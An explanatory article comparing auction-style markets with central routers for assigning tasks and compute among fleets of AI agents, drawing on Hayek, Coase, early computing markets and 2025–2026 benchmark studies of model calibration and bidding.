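# Markets and central control for fleets of AI agents: average performance, spread of outcomes and strategic behaviour

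## Markets and central control as ways to run a fleet of AI agents

A fleet of AI agents is a set of agents, usually programs that give a language model tools and memory, that draw on the same tasks, budget or machines. Either a central controller or a market mechanism can determine which agent does which work and who gets resources when they are scarce. A central controller, which engineers also call a router, hub or orchestrator, is a single program or model that oversees the fleet and assigns the work. In a market mechanism, agents submit bids, asks or trades, and a rule turns these into an allocation and a set of payments. Neither idea began with AI. Economists debated central planning and market prices from the 1920s to the 1940s, and computer scientists have auctioned machine time since the 1960s.

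### Ten agents, four slots

Suppose a software company has ten coding agents, each working on a different bug, and a computing budget that covers four slots on an expensive model this hour. A slot would add $100 of value on the first agent's bug, $90 on the second's, $80, $70 and $30 on the next three, and $10 on each of the other five.

A controller reads the ten task descriptions, estimates how much a slot would add to each task, and gives slots to the four agents with the highest estimates. Suppose the second agent has just traced its bug to a single file, but its task description doesn't show this. The controller ranks it near the bottom and gives its slot to the agent with the $30 bug. The company gets 100 + 80 + 70 + 30 = $280. The second agent's discovery is private information, which is something an agent knows about its own ability, costs or needs that the allocator doesn't.

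In an auction, each agent bids what a slot is worth to its task, and the four highest bids win. If all ten bid honestly, the slots go to the $100, $90, $80 and $70 bugs, for a total of $340. An oracle, an imaginary allocator with full information, would make the same choice. No real controller is an oracle, so an experiment that compares a market with an oracle shows how far the market falls short of the best possible result, but not whether a company should install a market or a real central controller.

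Welfare is the total value an allocation creates minus its real costs. Payments between participants cancel out, since what one loses another gains. Efficiency is welfare divided by the best achievable welfare, so the controller above reaches 280/340, or 82%, and the honest auction reaches 100%. But bidding also has real costs, because an agent has to work out what a slot is worth, perhaps with several model calls. At $2 a bid, the auction's welfare is $320, still more than the controller's $280. At $8 a bid, it falls to $260, and the company would have done better with the controller. The break-even cost is $6 a bid if the controller costs nothing to run, an assumption that favours the controller.

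Whether the agents bid honestly depends on the payment rule. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so it has a reason to bid less, which economists call bid shading. If the agent with the $70 bug lowers its bid to $25, the $30 bug takes its slot, and the total drops from $340 to $300 before bidding costs.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. With four identical slots and agents that want one each, the equivalent rule charges all four winners the fifth-highest bid, here $30. An agent's bid decides whether it wins but doesn't affect the price it pays. If the agent with the $70 bug bids less than $70, the only possible effect is to lose a slot it would have gladly bought, and if it bids more, the only possible effect is to win a slot at more than $70. Bidding $70 is therefore its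 best strategy whatever the others do, provided the agents don't collude and each knows what a slot is worth to it. The last condition can be hard for a language model to meet. An agent is well calibrated if its stated chance of success matches how often it succeeds, and a badly calibrated agent will outbid better ones without meaning to cheat.

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask. An agent that finishes early might offer its slot at $20 while another bids $50. A trade at any price between the two creates $30 of welfare, and the price determines how the agents split it. Nisan (1998) built both one-sided and double auctions for computer time, checked their efficiency by analysis and simulation, and favoured using them.

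### One owner or many

In the example one company owns the agents and the slots, so the money is only a way of keeping accounts. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, observed that in such a case the currency circulates inside the system. Running the market takes some computation, which is worthwhile only if the prices carry useful information. Unlike an ordinary market authority, a single owner can also read its agents' logs, overrule the auction, and build the agents to follow its rules. Wellman (1993), in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, pointed out that a designer can make agents take prices as given even when there are so few of them that each could move the price. With a language model, the designer has to do this through training and instructions, which control behaviour less reliably than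 code does.

Now suppose the ten agents belong to ten companies that rent slots from the same cloud provider, and each company wants its own bug fixed. If a controller asks how urgent each job is, every company will say its job is very urgent. A payment rule at least makes exaggerating expensive. The useful measure here is often the price of anarchy, which is the welfare of the worst equilibrium as a fraction of the best possible welfare. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A value of 1 means that selfish play causes no loss of welfare.

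Internal markets and markets among rivals pose different problems, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other. Both can fail because agents are wrong about themselves, but a market among rivals can also fail because agents lie about themselves.

A system can be decentralised without being a market, though people use the two words as if they meant the same thing. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes Worms, an early system of Xerox workstations in which pieces of a program kept looking for idle machines and copying themselves onto them. It had no central controller and no prices. Another system, Enterprise, had bids but no prices: a client announced a job, idle machines replied with estimated completion times, and the client usually picked the earliest. Without prices, the client could not choose a slow, cheap machine over a fast, expensive one. Markets can also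 have central components, since most auctions have an auctioneer.

### Averages and bad runs

Suppose the company tries each arrangement for ten runs and scores every run from 0 to 10. The controller scores 7 each time. The market scores 8 in nine runs and 2 in one.

| | Controller | Market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Median | 7 | 8 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.8 |
| Worst run in ten | 7 | 2 |

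The market's mean is 0.4 higher, but its tail risk is worse. Spread is how much outcomes differ, here between repeated runs. Tail risk is the chance and size of rare, very bad outcomes, which researchers measure by a low percentile or by the average of the worst few per cent of cases. The company should choose the market if a 2 means that a release slips by a day, but probably not if it means that an agent wiped the customer database, because the higher mean wouldn't make up for that damage.

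With these scores, the market has the higher mean as long as fewer than one in six runs are bad. A small experiment can give some information about means but very little about tails. If the true rate of bad runs is one in ten, a ten-run experiment will contain no bad runs about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The market will then tie with the controller on standard deviation and beat it on every other line of the table.

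Spread can also mean how much outcomes differ between the people the agents serve. A market could score exactly 8 in every run and still leave the same user with nothing each time.

### Why prices, and why firms

The classic case for prices is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued that planners had misdescribed the economic problem. Finding the best allocation would be a matter of logic if one person knew all the relevant facts, but those facts are scattered among many people in pieces that often contradict each other. Many of these facts concern "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-idle machine, a surplus stock or a steamer about to sail with an empty hold. This knowledge is hard to capture in statistics, which lump together things whose small differences matter to the decision, and it quickly goes out of date.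 Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

That person still has to fit the decision to everybody else's, and prices help with this. Hayek's example is tin. When a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and tin users all over the world use less without needing to know which of the two happened. In the fleet, when three agents hit hard bugs at once, the price of a slot rises from $30 to $60, and agents with easy bugs switch to a smaller model without needing an explanation.

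Hayek wrote that even a single mind with all the data could not rework the whole plan at every small change. It would have to attach a number to each scarce resource and adjust by those numbers. A competent controller therefore calculates something like prices, so a single owner choosing between a market and central control is partly choosing where that calculation happens and what information goes into it.

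Inside a company, an employee changes departments because a manager orders it, not because relative wages have changed. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that companies exist because using the price mechanism has costs, and economists still start from this explanation. Traders have to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A buyer that cannot yet specify what it will need may prefer one loose contract that lets it give directions later, which is roughly what employment is. But as a firm grows, each additional transaction costs more to organise, and the manager makes more mistakes in allocating resources. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm. One of Coase's illustrations is a department store, which can allot floor space by authority or let its sections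 bid for it.

The $6 break-even in the coding fleet is a small example of Coase's margin. Hayek's argument explains why the controller lost $60 when it lacked information, and Coase's adds the cost of recovering that money.

### Markets inside computers

In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a PDP-1, a machine that served one user at a time. The price moved with demand, and more important projects could get better access. Waldspurger and colleagues count this hand-run "futures market" among the predecessors of their own work. In Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), the machines themselves negotiated, with nodes that had tasks to assign dealing with nodes that might be able to do them. Smith demonstrated the protocol on a distributed sensing problem. Miller and Drexler later proposed "agoric" systems (from *agora*, the Greek market place), in which pieces of software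 would own resources, charge each other for services and pass the costs on to the final user. They drew on Hayek to argue for markets, since an operating system's fixed rules cannot take into account the merits of a particular job at a particular moment. But they also drew on Coase to argue that for a small enough transaction even the simplest accounting costs more than it saves, so they expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

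Spawn ran a market for processor time on a real network. Owners of idle workstations sold slices of time in sealed-bid second-price auctions, and large simulations bought them, spreading to more machines when prices were low and fewer when they were high. Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that price-based management can work in a real distributed system. But they were uneasy about the analogy with human markets, because programs decide orders of magnitude faster than people and may be much less diverse. Earlier studies of such systems had also found large oscillations and chaotic behaviour.

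Wellman supplied the mathematics. His system, WALRAS, treats a planning problem as an artificial economy and looks for a competitive equilibrium: a set of prices at which every agent's purchases are the best it can afford and every good's supply equals its demand. Under standard assumptions such an equilibrium exists, and at it no agent can do better without another doing worse. (This is weaker than maximal welfare.) The textbook way to find it is trial and error,

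new price = old price + *k* × (demand − supply),

with *k* a small positive constant, repeated for every good until nothing changes. WALRAS uses a variant in which agents submit whole demand curves and a separate auction clears each good. Both methods are certain to settle if a rise in one good's price never reduces the demand for another. Goods that agents need together break this condition. If a coding agent can use a model slot only along with a test machine, dearer slots mean fewer bids for test machines as well, and the prices may never come to rest. Wellman also had the impression, without a precise result, that the work of finding an equilibrium depends heavily on the number of goods and much less on the number of agents. That is mildly good news for large fleets that share a few resources.

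The idea still did not catch on. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, attributed the early loss of interest to the fact that time-shared computers mostly had cooperative users and one organisation in control, so elaborate pricing gave little benefit for its complexity. They thought shared research networks with many self-interested parties would need markets more, but listed several obstacles. Users could not say what four hours of processor time was worth to them a week before a deadline, or predict how much a job would need. Home-made currencies malfunctioned: heavy users ran out, others hoarded, and each new member arrived with fresh credit that pushed prices up.

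### What AI agents change

Many of those obstacles arise because human attention is limited. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. An agent could, for example, complete a bidding form with a thousand lines. On this view, market designs that were attractive in theory but impractical become usable, and firms change what they make themselves and what they buy. The paper leaves the net effect on welfare open, partly because easier search can also congest a market.

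But coordination is also getting cheaper inside firms. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that the usual limits on firm size, such as slow communication and staff who would rather not work, seem to be specific to humans. The costs of using a market and of organising work inside a firm are both falling, and Coase's theory alone does not predict which will fall faster.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, come down on the side of the centre. They answer Hayek directly: AI turns local, unspoken knowledge into data that can travel, and it lets one decision-maker process far more of it. Their model has a headquarters and local managers who invest effort in assets such as a café's ovens. While the local knowledge stays in a manager's head, the manager should own the ovens. Headquarters can do nothing with them alone, and taking them away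 weakens the manager's reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Once the knowledge can move, two other quantities matter. One is λ, the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort. The other is α, the share of that return which the manager could get alone. For *N* similar managers and a headquarters able to process *K* of their assets, central ownership gives the higher surplus whenever

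λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten managers and α = 0.2, central ownership is guaranteed to win if λ is above about 2.5 when headquarters can process only five assets, or above about 1.24 when it can process all ten. It can also win below these thresholds, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In the coding fleet, this amounts to a controller with a context window long enough to read all ten agents' working logs. It finds the second agent's discovery and picks the $340 allocation, and no one pays for a bid. This seems a strong argument for central control when everything has one owner, especially since the model's main force for decentralisation is that people work harder on what they own, and a company's own software agents lack that motive unless somebody trains it into them. The argument is much weaker when the agents have different owners, because a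 company whose agent could give a shared controller its knowledge in perfect digital form may still prefer to give it different information.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list exceptions. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, no contract covers every contingency, and signals take time to travel. A message takes minutes to reach Mars, for example, so a rover has to make decisions on its own. Their historical evidence is suggestive at best for AI fleets. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields chain had a headquarters system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples, and Walmart centralised its stocking decisions from 1987. These cases show that information technology can centralise decisions in retail, but the knowledge involved was mostly sales figures, which are easy to transfer.

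*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest recent case for agent markets. It predicts that agents acting for different people and firms will soon trade with each other on a large scale, whether or not anyone plans it, and that weighing so many people's preferences will exceed the capacity of any single coordinator. Markets would also reward specialists by passing credit back along a chain of agents that each contributed to a result. The paper argues that a system can use both markets and central oversight, at different scales. For fairness, it borrows an auction from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of an artificial currency and bids for shared resources such as computing power or priority slots. The outcome is fair if no user would rather have someone else's bundle and leftover currency than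 their own.

This is an untested design proposal, and most direct tests with language models as bidders date from 2025 and 2026. Tomašev and colleagues warn that equal budgets do not give equal skill in spending them, so users with better agents may still come out ahead, and people with no agent have no say in the auction. They also point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse faster than anyone could step in. They suggest giving agents a separate currency, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money, to keep a similar crash from spreading to the human economy.

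## Auctions that assign tasks among AI models

Most direct tests of markets for AI agents are auctions for tasks, usually programming tasks, because a test suite can check quickly and cheaply whether the winner did the job. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) gives the fullest account. It explains why such an auction should beat simpler rules and measures how well six language models could take part in one.

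### A cheap agent and an expensive one

In this model, a buyer gains *v* if an agent completes a task. One agent is cheap, and the other is expensive but more capable on average. Luck partly determines which tasks suit which agent. Before bidding, each agent privately learns whether it can do the task. The contract pays only for success, so an agent breaks even by bidding its cost divided by its chance of success. An agent therefore bids its cost if it knows it can do the task, and otherwise doesn't bid. The buyer accepts the lowest bid below *v*.

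Suppose the task is worth 10 and two agents could attempt it. The first would spend 1 on an attempt and has a 0.5 probability of being able to do the task. The second would spend 4 and has a 0.8 probability, independent of the first.

| Rule | Chance of success | Expected cost | Expected net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap agent only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Expensive agent only | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
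| Both in parallel | 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Market | 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Cheap agent, check, then expensive agent if needed | 0.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Running both agents is worth no more than running one, because the extra attempt costs exactly as much as the value it adds. The market gives the cheap agent every task it can do (half of them, at a net gain of 9) and the expensive agent the tasks that only it can do (another 40%, at a net gain of 6), for an average net gain of 4.5 + 2.4 = 6.9 per task. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the market never does worse than any of the three fixed rules at the top of the table. This follows because agents that perfectly predict which tasks they can do give the buyer all the information an oracle would have.

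Their proposition leaves out the rule in the last row, which needs no bids. Under this rule, a controller gives the task to the cheap agent, runs the tests, and calls in the expensive agent only if they fail. It always spends 1 and half the time spends another 4, so it nets 9 − 1 − 2 = 6.0 on average. This captures 2.0 of the market's 2.9 advantage over the fixed rules. The market gains the other 0.9 by never starting an attempt that will fail, which saves 0.5 on the cheap agent's failures and 0.4 on tasks that neither agent can do.

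So most of the gain is possible without a market, provided that checks are cheap and quick. Expensive checks would hurt the market nearly as much as the controller, because someone must also verify success before a contract pays for it. Slow checks would hurt the controller more, because it needs the result to decide whether to retry, while a buyer can wait a month for a customer's verdict before paying.

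The market's value of 6.9 also depends on agents judging their own abilities correctly. If each agent does so with probability *q* and bids whenever it believes it can do the task, the market's value is 7.8*q* − 0.9. This is lower than the retrying controller's value when *q* is under about 0.88, and lower than even the fixed rules' value when *q* is under about 0.63.

### How well models predict their own success

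Fradkin and Krishnan tested how well models predict their own success and token use on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects with tests that check whether a fix works. Six models released in late 2025 read each report and the commands for its tests, then estimated their chance of solving the task in one attempt and the number of tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) they would use.

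| Model | Actual success | Mean stated chance | Brier skill | Tokens used (thousands) | Tokens forecast (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | +0.06 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | +0.02 | 53 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | −0.11 | 56 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | −0.11 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | −0.20 | 25 | 2.9 |
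| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | −0.31 | 28 | 2.6 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Brier skill compares that score with the score from always forecasting the average success rate, and is negative when the constant forecast does better. Only the two Claude models beat the constant forecast, and only slightly. The models' success rates lie within about five percentage points of each other, but their stated chances of success range from 61% to 93%. An auction that uses these stated chances without adjusting them will mostly rank the models by how confident their forecasts tend to be.

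Some of the error may come from the test itself. In the actual runs, the models had a shell, test results and several rounds of revision, but the forecasting question, as Fradkin and Krishnan describe it, didn't mention these. Forecasts for a single patch written without them would reasonably be lower for both token use and the chance of success. The omission can't explain Gemini's overconfidence, though.

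Fradkin and Krishnan then put a short record at the top of the question, giving the model's success rate on the other tasks, its average stated chance of success, and how far it had underestimated its token use. The mean stated chance across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. Brier skill improved from −0.107 to −0.022, still slightly worse than the constant forecast. The record corrected the average, but the models remained poor at predicting which tasks they would fail, and an auction needs that information to assign tasks well.

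A simulated auction translated the forecasts into money. Each model bid alone against a random reserve price between $0 and $1. If its bid was below the reserve, it won the task at the reserve price, so it had no reason to misstate its break-even point. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the bids with the formula

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*,

where *p* is the stated chance of success and $2 is a penalty for failure. With this penalty, any *p* below two thirds puts the bid above $1, even if tokens are free, and the model cannot win. GPT-5.2, with its average of 63%, won 5.4% of its auctions and earned $0.006 per task. An oracle that knew which tasks GPT-5.2 could solve would have earned $0.385. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and earned $0.303, against $0.391 for its oracle. Yet the two models had solved exactly the same share of the tasks. Giving the models their records hardly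 changed the profits: the average gap to the oracle went from $0.24 to $0.23.

### Fifty bugs and six bidders

The next experiment let the six models compete for real work. Fradkin and Krishnan built a scaffold, the software that hands a model its tasks and tools, and ran it on 50 of the bugs. For each bug, every model stated a chance of success *p* and an ask, the payment it wanted for a working fix. The operator then ranked the bids by

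score = *p* × (utility − ask) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected cost.

Utility was 90 credits for every task. Each model's score combined the operator's gain from a success, weighted by its probability, with the loss from a failure. The model with the highest positive score wrote a single patch and could not run the tests first. If the patch failed, a different model got one final attempt.

The penalty was proportional to 0.5 + *p*, so that a confident bidder would lose more credits if it failed. But the score multiplies the penalty by the bidder's own 1 − *p*. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts (1 − *p*)(0.5 + *p*) from 0.44 to 0.14, so an exaggerated claim improves a bidder's rank by both raising its expected gain and lowering its expected penalty. The penalty can discourage exaggeration only if the bidder changes its behaviour after losing credits.

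| Arrangement | Bugs fixed out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, rerun | 23 |
| Market, bidders given their track records | 28 |
| Central router, same six models | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, same scaffold | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, scaffold with better tools | 37 |
| Oracle choosing among the six, better tools | 42 |

In the first run, the market fixed 29 bugs and GPT-5.2 alone fixed 24. Both had two attempts at each bug, but the market could draw on six models and had to switch models after a failure. To separate the effect of bidding from that of using several models, Fradkin and Krishnan kept the six models and replaced the auction with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that assigned the work based on task descriptions, expected costs and summaries of each worker's reputation. The router fixed 27 bugs, while a rerun of the market under the same conditions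 fixed 23. Because the router did well without bidding, Fradkin and Krishnan credit the market's first-run advantage to the diversity of the models. They caution, however, that two runs of the same market differed by six bugs, as much as the arrangements they wanted to compare.

The two-agent example helps to explain this. The live "market" already used the controller's rule of trying, checking and retrying, and the test suite made checking nearly free. The bids determined only the order in which the models tried.

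In the rerun, tasks often went to poorly suited models. Gemini won many tasks by bidding aggressively, but its patches were weak, and each failure used up one of the two attempts that a better-suited model could have had. One overconfident bidder can therefore lower the output of a whole fleet, even if the other models bid sensibly. Gemini had matched the best models in earlier runs with better tools, so a model's past performance may be a poor guide when its working environment changes.

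In the last variant, each model saw its own history. It had to start from its past success rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and raise the figure only if there was direct evidence that the task was easier than average. This market fixed 28 bugs, one more than the router.

All of these differences are much smaller than the effect of the tools. GPT-5.2 fixed 13 more bugs when it could run tests and revise its work. In another check, it fixed 35 through a different coding scaffold with twice the time limit, but used 321 million tokens, about 55 times as many as the first market run. On this evidence, a company choosing between an auction and a router would do better to improve its scaffold first. The better scaffold's heavy token use is also a reason to allocate tasks well, by whatever method, because nobody would want to use that many tokens on bugs that a single patch could fix.

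### A market against a hub

Krishnan's later blog essay on Strange Loop Canon, *Why Coase needs Hayek*, compared a market with a more ambitious kind of central control. He wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In one setup, a strong model did the tasks alone. In another, a hub split each task among three workers, had their answers criticised, and revised them. In the market, three models bid for each task and a judge assessed the winner's answer. Another model could try if the winner failed, and the models' reputations carried over from task to task.

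| | Mean score out of 10 | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One strong model | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub | 6.7 | $5.33 |

Krishnan's hub lost on both counts, but it had a different job from the router in MarketBench, which only chose a worker for each whole task. The hub had to split each task into parts and recombine them, and either step could spoil good work. It came first on one coding task, a refactoring job that divided neatly into validation, discount logic and assembling the results. The hub's poor result is therefore mostly evidence about splitting up work, and provides little evidence about whether a central program can choose the right worker.

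The solo model came first on two of the five coding problems and tied on another. Krishnan thinks this is because these problems suit one continuous line of thought, with the whole design held in one place. On the reasoning problems, the market averaged 7.1, the hub 5.2 and the solo model 5.1. He thinks that problems with one right answer and several ways of reaching it benefit from independent attempts. But he also notes that most of the market's lead came from a single probability problem, because only the market runs found its answer, 10/33. One problem can move a five-task average by up to 2 points, which is the market's entire lead over the solo model. Results on the synthesis problems fell between those for coding and reasoning.

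The market also left four of 15 coding runs unfilled, while GPT-5.2 took nine and Claude Opus took two. In the two-agent model, the market beats a retrying controller only because agents can turn work down, and they turn down only what they can't do. Agents that misjudge their abilities will also turn down work they could have done, and the owner of the bug is then worse off than with a controller that orders an agent to try.

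### Correcting the bids

Fradkin and Krishnan propose a scoring auction to deal with agents that misjudge their own abilities. The winner is the bidder with the best combination of price and quality. The economist Yeon-Koo Che analysed such auctions for procurement in 1993, and advertising auctions similarly weight bids by predicted relevance. An AI agent's quality score could draw on how well its stated chances of success have matched its results, its reputation on similar tasks, and how often an independent checker has accepted its work. A cheap but unreliable agent would then lose to a more expensive one that bids accurately.

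Somebody has to keep those records and decide which past tasks count as similar. Fradkin and Krishnan acknowledge that central routers already use the same inputs, so the remedy brings central information back into the market. The bidder still contributes its price and whatever it knows about the current task. If that knowledge adds little to the record, as the small effect of the history notes suggests for these six models, the auction is nearly the same as a router with a bidding step added. The alternative is to improve the models' own bids. *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, an essay by Krishnan and Fradkin, argues that developers should train models to assess their own abilities and costs.

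A working example of the correction comes from Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*. A planner breaks a question into units, and each candidate model states its confidence on each unit. A statistical correction, fitted on public benchmarks and adjusted for the type of task, turns that confidence into an estimate *p̂* of the model's real accuracy. The system then calculates

score = *p̂*^γ − β × cost,

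where γ (at most 1) makes small differences among high confidences count for less, and β sets how much the owner cares about money and speed. No model names a price or receives a payment, so this is an auction mainly in form.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, Agora scored 71.9%, against 68.1% for its stronger model alone and 69.3% for the best rival router. Part of this gain comes from the planner. Zhou and colleagues skipped the planner on two benchmarks, which test the allocation more cleanly. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, Agora scored 44.4%, barely above the stronger model's 44.2% and below the 45.4% of a rule that started with the weaker model and switched to the stronger one when the weaker model's answers disagreed. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the correction, which had been trained on competitive programming. On SPIQA, which asks about figures in scientific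 papers, Agora's reasoning score was 65.0, against 60.5 for the better single model. One of its two models was better at finding the right figure and the other at strict reasoning. Past accuracy seems to be useful for assigning tasks when the new tasks resemble the old ones and the models have clearly different strengths.

Bidders with different owners may also exaggerate on purpose. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this through the payment. Each provider reports its chance of success and its cost, and its score is the task's value times that chance, minus the cost. The provider with the highest positive score wins. It receives the full value of the task if the buyer's check accepts the work and nothing otherwise. In both cases, it pays the runner-up's score.

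Suppose a task is worth 10. Provider A has a 0.9 chance of success at a cost of 2, which gives a score of 7, and provider B has a 0.6 chance at a cost of 1, which gives 5. A wins and pays B's score, so its expected profit is the expected value of 9, minus 5, minus its cost of 2, which leaves 2. If B claims it is certain to succeed, its score rises to 9 and it wins, but it pays A's score and its expected profit is 6 − 7 − 1 = −2, so it does better to report its true chance and lose.

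This rule removes the reward for lying but doesn't prevent honest errors. If B mistakenly reports that it is certain to succeed, it still wins the task from A. An independent company that kept making this error would run out of money, but in a fleet with one owner the losses are only accounting entries and have no effect unless the controller acts on them. Payment also depends on the check, so if the check is lenient, providers are paid for bad work and those who can pass it are drawn to bid. A winner that fails owes money, so providers must deposit a reserve in advance. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the welfare lost to both kinds of error, and in their benchmark tests the auction gave a better trade-off between cost and quality than central routers.

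### Plans and samples as evidence

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, bid for each task by submitting a short plan. The system estimates cost from the model's price and the length of the plan, because longer plans tend to lead to longer runs that fail more often. It estimates value from the scores that all four models give the plan and from a statistical measure of how much information the plan contains. The plan with the lowest cost minus value provisionally wins. Models cheaper than the provisional winner can then look up winning and losing plans for similar past tasks and submit a better plan.

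The test had 753 search and coding tasks, which took human experts between a few seconds and an hour. On the easiest tasks, the smallest model succeeded about nine-tenths as often as the largest. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded a quarter as often in search and a sixth as often in coding. A fleet would therefore benefit a lot from knowing in advance which tasks are hard.

| | Search: success | Search: $ per million tokens | Coding: success | Coding: $ per million tokens |
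| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model alone | 63.8% | 0.36 | 58.4% | 0.36 |
| Strategy auction | 67.3% | 0.21 | 61.1% | 0.27 |
| Strategy auction without memory | 66.4% | 0.24 | 59.9% | 0.27 |
| Best router that reads only the task | 63.0% | 0.33 | 58.4% | 0.36 |
| Cascade (try, check, retry) | 61.0% | 0.51 | 50.4% | 0.57 |

The auction can beat the largest model because that model fails on some tasks that the small ones can do. It sometimes answered from memory when it should have searched, or over-engineered an easy problem, and these mistakes were often visible in its plans before any work began. Bidding and judging together took under 1% of the tokens.

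The cascade is the retrying controller from the two-agent example, but here it cost more than the largest model alone and did worse. It did worse because a trained model had to judge from a long run whether the answer was right, and it judged poorly. The two-agent example assumed a perfect check, and the bugs in MarketBench came with test suites. A controller that can't detect failure accepts bad answers from cheap models and pays for unnecessary second attempts, so information gathered before the work starts becomes more valuable.

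Fradkin and Krishnan say the strategy auction doesn't count as a market, because the agents don't price their own success and cost under a rule that rewards honesty. All the prices come from a central formula with weights tuned on training tasks. The experiment supports asking the agents for evidence, but a central controller can do that too. The experiment used small models from one family, and its dollar figures are prices per token, so they don't reflect how many tokens each arrangement used.

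A controller can go further and buy its evidence. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, treat routing as a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. Pandora faces several closed boxes, pays to open any of them, and keeps the best prize she has found. Every box has a reservation price *u*, which satisfies

expected value of max(prize − *u*, 0) = cost of opening.

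She opens the boxes in descending order of *u* and stops once the best prize she has found exceeds the *u* of every unopened box.

In the two-agent example, suppose the controller can pay 0.2 to learn whether an agent can do the task. The cheap agent is worth 9 with probability 0.5, so 0.5 × (9 − *u*) = 0.2 and *u* = 8.6. For the expensive agent, 0.8 × (6 − *u*) = 0.2 and *u* = 5.75. The cheap agent has the higher *u*, so the controller inspects it first and inspects the expensive agent only if the cheap one can't do the task. On average, the controller spends 0.3 on inspection and nets 6.6, close to the market's 6.9, without needing bids.

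Real inspections are less reliable. For mathematics problems, Fisch and colleagues let the router read the first 20 tokens of a model's reasoning and predict whether the answer would be right. They measured loss as the penalty for inspecting plus the shortfall from the oracle's choice, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. The loss was 0.105 for their router, 0.117 for a router that never inspected and 0.128 for one that always did. For factual questions that might need a document search, the figures were 0.118, 0.150 and 0.141.

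In the same study, a bidder also made this calculation. A specialist with private documents may know better than any router whether it can answer a question. It sees a price, set by the best rival's estimated value, and decides whether to examine the question more closely before buying the right to answer. This improved the allocation when the rivals' estimates were accurate. When they were noisy, the specialist's own profit rose but the overall allocation got worse, because the specialist rightly refused questions whose price was too high, and those questions went to rivals less able to answer them. Gemini's bids similarly worsened the allocation in the MarketBench rerun, where an inflated estimate of one agent's value kept better agents out.

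### Bidders that learn from profit

The models in MarketBench date from late 2025, and no rerun with late-2026 models appears to be public. In the nearest follow-up, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (October 2026), Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues drop self-reports altogether, citing MarketBench's calibration results as the reason. They attach to each agent a small neural network that learns from past profits what a task is worth to the agent and how far below that value to bid.

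Gemp and colleagues' market handles tasks with several steps. An agent buys the half-finished task from the previous agent, works on it and sells it to the next, and the last agent collects the reward. The resale prices pass credit back along the chain, an idea taken from the "bucket brigade" described by the computer scientist John Holland in 1985. But each step needs competing buyers. A lone buyer can bid almost nothing, so the seller can't cover its costs and drops out, which removes a buyer from the step before. In a simulated translation task with one agent per step, this made the whole chain fail. With four agents per step, the chain kept working under every bidding method they tried.

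In the largest test, agents with separate document collections sold evidence to an agent that wrote the answers. All of the agents used the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| | Success | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market, best learning method | 73.4% | 0.102¢ |
| Market, standard reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 0.053¢ |
| One central agent, same model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ |
| One central agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ |

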